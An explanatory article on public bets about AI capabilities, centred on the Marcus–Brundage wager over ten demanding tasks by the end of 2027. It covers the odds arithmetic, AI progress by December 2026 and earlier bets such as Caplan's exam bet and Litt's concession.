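# Public bets on AI capabilities and the Marcus–Brundage wager on 2027

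## The Marcus–Brundage wager and how its odds work

A public bet on AI capabilities is an agreement between people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will improve. They publish what AI would have to do by some date and the sum each side will give up if it is wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made such a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, on 30 December 2024. Brundage bet that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do at least eight of ten demanding intellectual tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage is right, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he is wrong. As of December 2026, the bet has a little over a year left.

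### How the two men came to bet

Brundage had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, two months earlier, after six years there, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability, though definitions differ. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model with unusually strong results in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. The same day Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than humans "in nearly every cognitive domain" was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He reasoned that companies already had the method. They had learned that a large neural network, after imitating text from the internet, could improve by trial and error at any well-defined task. They could keep scaling this up with bigger data centres, agents that operate computers, and AI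 doing more of the AI research. He saw no need for a new paradigm, though he admitted he had no airtight argument.

A day later, Marcus wrote in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that the best results were impressive, but that the public had seen only a demonstration with examples OpenAI had chosen. Hardly anyone outside the company had tried o3, and he saw no evidence that it would work reliably on open-ended problems. His doubts rested on his argument of 26 years that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and worse on others. He did not claim that AGI would never come, but he complained that people would soon announce it without having said beforehand what would count. He wanted them to set their criteria in advance and bet money on them, as he had done.

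Marcus had publicly offered bets more than once. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described a five-task challenge to Elon Musk that already contained the programming and mathematics tasks of the later wager, and Marcus challenged Musk again in April 2024 in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Nobody has yet accepted either offer. Brundage did accept a bet, and he and Marcus discussed several versions of the terms before settling on a final text.

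### What they signed

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, began with the stakes. A stake is what a party gives up if it loses, so Brundage's stake is $20,000 and Marcus's is $2,000. The odds are the ratio of the two stakes, here 10:1, with Brundage risking ten times what Marcus does. The rest of the text consists mostly of resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won. For Brundage to win, AI must be able to do eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

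1. Follow a new mainstream film, including its twists, its jokes and its characters' motives.
2. Reliably answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases.
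6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a language that a computer can check, which mathematicians call formalisation.

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 also require that humans take little or no part in the work. The parties judged that four of the ten tasks are ones ordinary adults might be expected to do, two require an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people alive. All ten come from lists Marcus had published earlier. The two men dropped his physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and they did not want the result to depend on advances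 in hardware.

A task counts if it is technically feasible for an AI to do it at modest cost, even if nobody has made one do it. The parties put that cost at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They didn't want a task to fail merely because no company had a commercial reason to try it. This helps Brundage, but it may also force a ruling on an attempt nobody has made. Such a ruling would be awkward for a task like writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, because someone would have to judge the quality of a screenplay that doesn't exist.

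Ten separate systems, one for each task, would not satisfy the terms. Some tailoring is allowed, on the reasoning that no human writes a great screenplay without having seen a film, but its cost must stay low enough that the result is not a system built for a single task. The judges decide where tailoring ends and a separate system begins.

Judges agreed on by both parties apply the resolution criteria, but Marcus and Brundage named none when they published the bet. They said the judges may consult whomever they wish and take months to decide, so a verdict could come well into 2028. Marcus is not a judge, but in the comments under the post he indicated how he would use such discretion. If a film leaves a question open, he said, a great answer from an AI would be that it is hard to say, with considerations on each side.

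A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that the bet seems open to cherry-picking, since a system might produce one clean legal brief by luck. The objection has some force, because the word "reliably" appears in the tasks on novels and code but not in the one on briefs. The parties did set a pass mark for task 10, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who first framed the challenge. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics. The proofs in those papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or that can be traced back to those libraries with a limited amount of further reading. For the other nine tasks, the judges will have to decide how many successes are enough.

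### Working out the odds

Call Brundage's chance of winning *p*. Treat the other man's stake as the prize, and leave aside for the moment that it goes to charity. Brundage then gains $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so his expected gain, the average result if he could make the same bet many times over, is

2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*) = 22,000*p* − 20,000.

This is zero when *p* is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, which is Brundage's break-even probability. In any bet of this kind, a bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Marcus's is 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. The expected gains at a few values of *p* are shown below.

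| Brundage's chance of winning | Brundage's expected gain | Marcus's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | −$16,260 | +$16,260 |
| 50% | −$9,000 | +$9,000 |
| 91% (exactly 10/11) | $0 | $0 |
| 95% | +$900 | −$900 |
| 99% | +$1,780 | −$1,780 |

To expect a profit, Brundage has to believe that his chance of winning, the *p* in the formula, is above 91%. That estimate has to account for both the progress of AI and the risk that AI writes very good novels but the judges decline to call them Pulitzer-calibre.

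Readers can infer almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs from the same odds. He comes out ahead on average if Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, whereas Brundage needs it to be above 91%. Marcus could put the chance at 80%, thinking AI will probably do eight of the tasks, or at 1%, and find the bet attractive either way. Marcus and Brundage added an update explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. The update is meant to stop readers from concluding from the $2,000 and $20,000 stakes that Marcus gives himself one chance in eleven.

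A bet's break-even probability can be far from what either party believes, as shown by another bet in which both parties published their estimates. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against $25,000 from Marcus (a different Marcus). Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5,000/30,000, or 16.7%. He puts the chance at roughly a quarter, and Marcus puts it at about 4%. Both therefore expect to gain, and nobody could have worked out either estimate from the stakes.

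Gary Marcus's own view has to be inferred from his other writing. Just after the wager, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he would not be shocked if the number were zero. On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which is also the wager's deadline. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) seriously doubted this and used the ten tasks to explain why. These statements don't give an exact probability, but they imply one far from 80%.

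Outside forecasters favored Marcus to win. In early January 2025, the 54 people who had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a site that collects many people's probabilities, gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410, but he put up nearly fifty times that amount.

### What the charity pledge changes

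Neither man can make money from the wager. The loser donates his stake to a charity the winner chooses, and both men pledged to donate the same amounts even if they win. If Brundage wins, for example, he still gives his $20,000, but to a charity he picks himself. Charities therefore receive $22,000 in either case, and the bet decides only who chooses them. Marcus and Brundage said they made the pledge because they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money.

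How this affects the odds depends on what would have happened without the bet. Suppose each man would have given the same sum anyway to a charity he likes, and Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. If Brundage loses, his $20,000 goes to the charity he thinks does less good, which he values as a loss of 20%, or $4,000. If he wins, Marcus's $2,000 goes to the charity he prefers, a gain of $400. His break-even probability is 4,000/4,400, which is again 91%. The 20% discount cancels out because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

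The threshold is unchanged, but Brundage's loss if he is wrong falls from $20,000 to $4,000. If he had thought the two charities equally good, he would have had nothing to lose and could have accepted any odds. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of his confidence, because he had less reason to check that he was really 91% sure than someone giving up $20,000 he would otherwise have kept. Brundage may have cared more about putting his view on record in a form that others could test. He mainly stands to lose some of his reputation as a forecaster.

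The 91% break-even figure assumes that the donations would have happened anyway. If the money goes to charity only because of the bet, each man pays his stake whether he wins or loses, and the outcome affects only where the $22,000 goes. The break-even point then depends on how much each man values charitable giving.

### Whether Brundage let Marcus off too easily

Some people who expect fast progress disliked the terms. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For January 2025* (2025), the psychiatrist and widely read blogger Scott Alexander agreed with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and others that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. To Alexander, Marcus's public statements all sound like the claim that modern AI is mostly hype and does nothing like thinking, but the wager is about whether AI will produce Nobel-calibre science and Pulitzer-calibre books within three years. A person could reject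 everything Marcus says about present-day AI and still think it won't. Alexander did not blame Marcus for taking the best terms he could find, but he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 and fall just short on the book. Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists even though progress had been faster than nearly all of them expected.

Alexander's example does not quite work as he put it, because Brundage can miss two of the ten tasks and would still win if the Pulitzer book were the only failure. But the general complaint holds. Three of the tasks demand prize-calibre work and Brundage needs eight to win, so he cannot win unless AI reaches the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Even if he were certain of the other seven tasks and treated the three prizes as independent, he would need to give each about a 55% chance to reach 91% overall. They are hardly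 independent, since one strict panel will judge them all and the same kind of system would attempt both the books and the screenplays, so the true requirement is higher.

Someone who bets on an unlikely event normally asks for favourable odds, risking little to win a lot. Brundage instead accepted a very high bar and staked ten times as much as Marcus on AI clearing it. One sceptical commenter under the post offered to join Marcus's side even if the bar were lowered to six or seven tasks. An even-odds bet on Marcus's own prediction, that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, would have tested his view of current AI much more directly.

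The terms look more reasonable as a test of Brundage. He had written that AI would soon surpass people in nearly every cognitive domain, and a list of tasks that ordinary adults can do would not have tested that claim. The parties described the bet as a trackable test of his stated views. Marcus also made a concession by endorsing the statement that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If Brundage wins, Marcus can hardly reply that the tasks were a poor measure of general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten is right that a win for Marcus would settle much less. It would show that Brundage had been overconfident about 2027, but not whether modern AI is mostly hype.

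The single threshold makes this worse, because Marcus wins whether AI manages seven of the tasks or none. Seven would be hard to reconcile with much of his scepticism, while none would vindicate nearly all of it. The results on individual tasks therefore provide most of the wager's evidence about the two men's views.

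## The ten tasks and how far AI had got by December 2026

The ten tasks count equally and Brundage can miss only two, so AI must do at least one of the three that require prize-calibre books, screenplays or scientific discoveries. If it does only one of those, it must also do all seven of the other tasks. If it does two, it needs six of the seven, and if it does all three, it needs five.

The bet is about what AI could do within its budget, even if nobody has made it do so. A public demonstration that meets a task's wording is enough to settle that task, but a task can't be ruled out just because there hasn't been one. Much of the evidence from 2026 consists of results on related problems, and the judges would have to infer from them what AI could do on the task itself.

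### Films and novels

For the film task, an AI must watch a mainstream film it has not seen, without reading reviews, follow the twists and know when to laugh. It must then summarise the film without spoilers or invented events, and explain what the characters want and how they change. The task for novels is much the same, except that the AI must answer questions "reliably".

A model that has read hundreds of reviews of a famous film can discuss it without having followed it. A fair test must therefore use films and novels released after the model's training data ended, and block web access. The parties set no numerical threshold for "reliably", so a model that answers nineteen questions well but invents a scene in answer to the twentieth might fail, even though it would do well in a literature exam.

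AI looks closer to passing the novel task than the film task. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual scoring of public forecasts, judged at the end of 2025 that AI could "perhaps" pass the novel task, and named no other task as a likely pass. That one-line judgement was not based on a test, though models have improved a good deal since. Films add two hours of pictures and sound, as well as comic timing. Recognising that a scene is meant to be funny as it plays is harder than explaining the joke afterwards.

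### Biographies, obituaries and legal briefs

The biographies and obituaries must be engaging, match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, and contain no "obvious hallucinations", meaning invented facts that a model presents as true. The word "obvious" helps Brundage, since the judges might miss a small error such as a wrong middle name. But a newspaper like the *Times* checks such details, so requiring its quality helps Marcus.

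The rule against invented cases in legal briefs is easier to apply, because a case either exists or it does not. A developer with the bet's budget could have a second program look up every citation and reject any draft with one it can't find. That program would miss real cases cited for something the court never held. The task doesn't mention that error, but a judge would hardly call a brief containing it "cogent" or "persuasive". Those words, and "engaging" for the obituaries, will probably cause more argument than the ban on inventions.

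In September 2026 Marcus still listed avoiding fabrication as something people usually manage and machines don't. His complaint concerns models in general, whereas the bet allows a system that checks its own drafts. The quality of the prose may be a bigger obstacle. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's scoring of ten predictions about AI, cited "how poor AI agents' writing still is" as a reason to doubt that they could finish a publishable mathematics paper by the end of the year. An obituary of *Times* quality depends even more on style than a research paper does.

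In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall, but an overall rank is little evidence of whether a court would find the model's briefs persuasive. The wager's judges would do better to have practising lawyers read some of them.

### Learning a new video game

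For this task, an AI must master the basics of "almost any" new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests something very similar. Its two-dimensional puzzle games come with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up called a provider adapter (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter in the results of 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

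Memory can account for much of a gap like this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its previous reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. With these two settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Better memory is useful in any game, so a model with these settings should not count as the kind of single-task system that the bet rules out. The standard run also cost under 3% of the bet's computing budget.

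Results on commercial games are more mixed. Planned Obsolescence recorded that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June the newer Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Both games are decades old and players have written many guides to them, so these runs reveal little about learning a new game. *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game, is a better test because it is recent. Using a harness built for the game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up. The six wins suggest a grasp of the basics, which is all the bet requires, but the harness makes them weaker evidence.

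Brundage has a good case on this task. Marcus could best reply by citing the words "almost any", because neither small puzzles nor card games require split-second reactions in a three-dimensional world.

### Ten thousand lines of bug-free code

The AI must "reliably" write more than 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert user. Gluing together existing libraries does not count.

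Professional programmers rarely write code that is literally "bug-free". Testing cannot prove that no bugs remain, and a plain-language description leaves gaps, so people can disagree about whether some behaviour is a bug. The judges will need a substitute standard, such as requiring the program to pass every test in a large set.

The evidence so far favours Marcus. Kan and colleagues called GPT-6.2 Astra "bad at" software engineering even though it led their benchmark overall. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model. The interface worked, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts for the researcher to use. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027, close to the bet's deadline.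 The wager is easier in one respect, because ten person-weeks leave time for many attempts.

AI has already written far more than 10,000 lines of correct code in one setting, computer-checked mathematical proofs, where the theorem defines exactly what the code must prove and a program detects every faulty step. For ordinary software, someone would first have to turn what the user wants into an equally exact specification, and a non-expert could not easily tell whether that specification was right.

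### Formalising proofs

The most prominent language for computer-checked proofs is Lean, which has a large shared library of formal results called mathlib.

The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Even a short paper could be nearly impossible to formalise, because a ten-page proof may cite a theorem whose own proof takes hundreds of unformalised pages. The amendment that followed Litt's discussion with Davis addresses this by limiting the test to proofs that rest on existing formal libraries, or that a reader can trace back to them by reading at most *N* further pages in other papers. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced. A small *N* would restrict the test to areas that the libraries already cover well, but a large one would bring back the original difficulty.

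The amendment eased the choice of papers but set a pass mark of 20 out of 20. If an AI formalises each paper with probability *q*, and the papers are independent, it passes with probability *q*²⁰. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would pass 82% of the time. Such high rates are more realistic for Lean proofs than for novels, because Lean reports failed proofs immediately and the system can try again. The bet's budget allows $50,000 of computing per paper.

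AI formalised mathematics on a very large scale in 2026. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in August and produced 249 pages of formal proof for about $2,000 of computing. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs from a larger OpenAI release that autumn and checking that they were internally consistent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, roughly eight times the size of mathlib. The Lean community certified the proof within a day.

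In each of these proofs, AI formalised an argument it had found or helped to find, and it could choose a route that suited Lean, whereas the bet requires it to follow other people's papers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe human proofs as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and scattered with small mistakes. The AI would have to fix all of these problems, and a serious error in one paper would rule out a perfect score. The judges would also have to confirm that each formal theorem matches the one in the paper, because Lean cannot check this. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* likewise says of the August results that a valid Lean proof may still prove something other than what its summary asserts.

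Even so, a system that can formalise the Riemann hypothesis can very probably formalise 20 papers whose foundations are already in a library. No other task on the list has stronger evidence that it is feasible within the budget.

### Books and screenplays

AI must write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, and Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement. "Calibre" means that the work need not win a prize or even be eligible for one, so the judges will have to decide for themselves how good it is. They could ask experienced readers to compare AI novels with recent prizewinners without knowing which is which, but the bet does not require this.

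Planned Obsolescence offers a rough measure of how well AI tells long stories. It predicted that AI would be able to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a simple interactive novel with two hours of play, as good as the trashiest examples on sale, and by August 2026 this was probably possible. A harder prediction, an original text game with at least ten hours of play that matched an admired work in the genre, was clearly still out of reach. A Pulitzer-calibre novel is harder still. Non-fiction of that standard also needs reporting or archival research, and an AI working almost alone would have to find material that nobody has put online.

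Of the three prize-level requirements, these two have the weakest evidence. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so if AI fails at both of these, he needs it to succeed at everything else on the list, including a Nobel-calibre discovery.

### Nobel-calibre discoveries

This task requires "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", made with little or no human involvement. It looked more achievable by the end of 2026 than it had in December 2024. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, and in September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Hundreds more results followed in October, along with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. A proof of the Riemann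 hypothesis followed in November. The autumn proofs meet some parts of the task's requirement better than others.

Their importance is the easiest part to defend. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but Navier–Stokes and Riemann are both Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called the Riemann proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that Metaculus forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July had put it in the 2040s.

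Marcus could object that mathematics is not science in the sense the bet intended. Lean can check a proof, but no comparable tool can check a theory of memory or a cancer drug, which require experiments. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), written by a neuroscientist who works with experimental data, raises the question of what the proof means for that kind of research. However, the parties did not exclude mathematics, and they listed formalisation as a separate task, so the judges could rule for either side.

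The "paradigm-shifting" requirement is harder to satisfy. No human has read the whole Riemann proof, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that these AI proofs have not done so. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, wrote that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. But Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes simple new ideas from Fourier analysis and a startling proposal by Claude about how to carry an older method over to the whole numbers. Scott Aaronson reported in his October post *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games conjecture for years, said the Unique Games proof introduces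 a completely new construction. Mathematicians may well find usable ideas in both proofs once they have digested them, and they have another year before the deadline.

The requirement of little or no human involvement is the biggest obstacle for the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he had combined two quite different ideas and guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus concluded that AI could not have done it alone, and by Alpöge's account the proof fails the requirement. The Erdős result comes closer to meeting it. Litt, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, calls it the one interesting result that AI had produced autonomously up to then, though people had to rewrite the proof for clarity. But mathematics has many greater problems. For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians disputed how much credit people deserved.

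A judge applying the words strictly to what AI had done by early December 2026 should probably say no, at least based on the Riemann proof. But the bet is about what will be feasible at the end of 2027. Brundage could argue that within thirteen months an AI will be able to supply the guidance that Alpöge gave, and that is reasonable to expect after the past year. Of the three prize tasks, he is most likely to win this one.

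### The verdicts so far

In early January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. They doubted that AI would do eight tasks by 2027, but were much more optimistic about single tasks with a later deadline. They gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of formalising arbitrary proofs by then. The 17% forecast predates every result from 2026.

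After 2025 ended, Marcus scored as correct his forecast that AI would do at most four of the tasks, and added that perhaps no system had done any of them. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked the forecast correct, but allowed that AI might have passed the reading task.

The two men still had very different expectations for 2027. During 2025 Brundage predicted, "very roughly", AI that was clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Since he accepts that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, he presumably expects to win.

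On 2 September 2026, before the Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and Riemann proofs, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was counting tasks solved, but the judges must count tasks that are feasible. His figure was defensible as a count of public demonstrations that met the full wording of the tasks, since nobody had run the 20-paper test, for example. But it was already too low as an estimate of what AI could do for $1 million, because OpenAI's model had produced ten formal proofs a month earlier for a small fraction of that sum.

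On 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else. He pointed out that the result depended on Lean and mathlib, which have no equivalent in fields like medicine. That is a serious objection to counting the proof as a sign of general intelligence, and it gives him an argument on the discovery task. It does not help him on formalisation, because the amended terms assume that libraries of formal mathematics are available.

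## Other public bets on AI and how they ended

Several other public bets on AI capabilities have ended, and the side that expected faster progress won each of them. Sometimes the loser conceded before AI had done what the terms required, and one winner declared victory almost three years too early. None of Marcus's earlier offers to bet reached a result.

### Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa matched the sum, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk did not accept. To win, he would have needed AI to do three of five tasks that Marcus had compiled with Ernest Davis. The 2027 wager reused four of them.

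| Task offered to Musk in 2022 | In the 2027 wager |
| --- | --- |
| Watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Kept, with the jokes added |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Kept |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Dropped |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Kept |
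| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Kept, and later limited to 20 papers that rest on existing libraries |

Musk's terms were much easier than Brundage's. Musk could have won even if AI failed the cooking task and one other, he would have had about two more years, and none of the tasks required work good enough to win a prize.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and moments later the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Marcus's open letter listed no tasks, so he and Musk would still have had to agree on what "smarter than any one human" meant. Marcus would have won under almost any reading, but Musk did not accept this offer either.

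His silence is weak evidence of what he believed. Wadhwa and Marcus themselves called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so the money gave him little reason to risk the embarrassment of losing.

### The milestones that Barnett and Besiroglu chose

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Two researchers who thought this strongly overstated, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a set date:

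- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A company trains a single model with about $1 billion of computing, or more than 10³⁰ calculations.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS at the first attempt.
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
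- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The offer came in two versions. A reader called Tomás B. took the one that ran to the start of 2026, with each side staking $500. Nathan Helm-Burger took the one that ran to the start of 2030, staking $1,500 against $500. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on the shorter bet, but only a 25% chance on the longer one. That is why Barnett could take the 2030 bet while saying that he would probably lose it.

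Readers objected that these odds did not test the claim in the original post. A taker had to think the milestones more than 50% likely by 2026 or more than 75% likely by 2030, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse both versions. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them much more likely than AGI itself. He had a point, but a refusal still would not show whether someone believed the 30% figure or thought it absurd.

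Barnett soon lost confidence after a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH. He put his chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly his break-even probabilities. By November 2022 he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

Barnett's main explanation was that he had not looked closely at the tests. When he downloaded the MATH problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The previous best score of 6.9%, which had made MATH look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model. On MMLU, guessing alone scores 25%. Incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. Spending on computing had been growing fast enough to reach $1 billion in time, and most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only choice he still considered sound.

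Barnett was right to doubt his milestones, since AI later met the benchmark and mathematics ones while the two physical ones remained unmet. But he also used their weakness to explain why losing had not changed his mind more. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life moved from around 2070 to 2047, which was still decades away. A bet on test scores could hardly settle when that would happen, and he had said from the start that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

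### Caplan's economics exams

Barnett was already betting on the other side by the time he conceded. In January 2023 he made a $500 bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies are grossly oversold.

*AI Bet!* sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which may take each exam only once. Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five of the six. Because Caplan is judging his own bet, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out an exam and replace it with an earlier one.

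Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three students had done better. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular writers had argued, but only 3 and 4 out of 10 on two that required applying economic theory to a new case. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years, but he refused to concede because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

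That estimate is plausible for GPT-4. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it will get fewer than five As about 11% of the time. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the answers himself and was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet either.

GPT-4 might have seen the answers, since Caplan had published them on his blog, although friends assured him it had not. Caplan reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it then scored 74 out of 90 on an exam from autumn 2023, where 50 was enough for an A. Barnett can now choose from far better models, so Caplan's chance of winning must be well below 10%. A defeat would be unusual for Caplan, who had made more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades and lost none, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024).

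### Litt's concession

Besiroglu changed sides too. In March 2025 he bet that AI would soon do first-rate mathematics on its own. His opponent was Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who prompted the 20-paper test in the 2027 wager. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, so Litt needed a 75% chance of winning to break even.

The terms in Besiroglu (2025), *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, require that by March 2030 the best AI models be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Fixing the standard at 2025 prevents an argument over whether the journal has since become more demanding. Litt decides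 whether the quality is high enough, so nobody has to submit a paper to the *Annals*.

This gave much power to the bettor who would lose money by saying yes, but he used it generously. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted him as expecting to lose. He conceded in early August, less than eighteen months into the five-year bet.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced its solutions to the ten open problems, which had resisted progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported in *1st August 2026* that each solution had cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of the bet's budget for one paper. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

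AI had not strictly met the criteria. "It still has not happened," Litt told Be Giant, though he expected it very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only a small part of mathematics. He had also thought that models lacked abilities needed for research, but they acquired some of these more easily than he expected and could do without others because they knew so much more than any mathematician.

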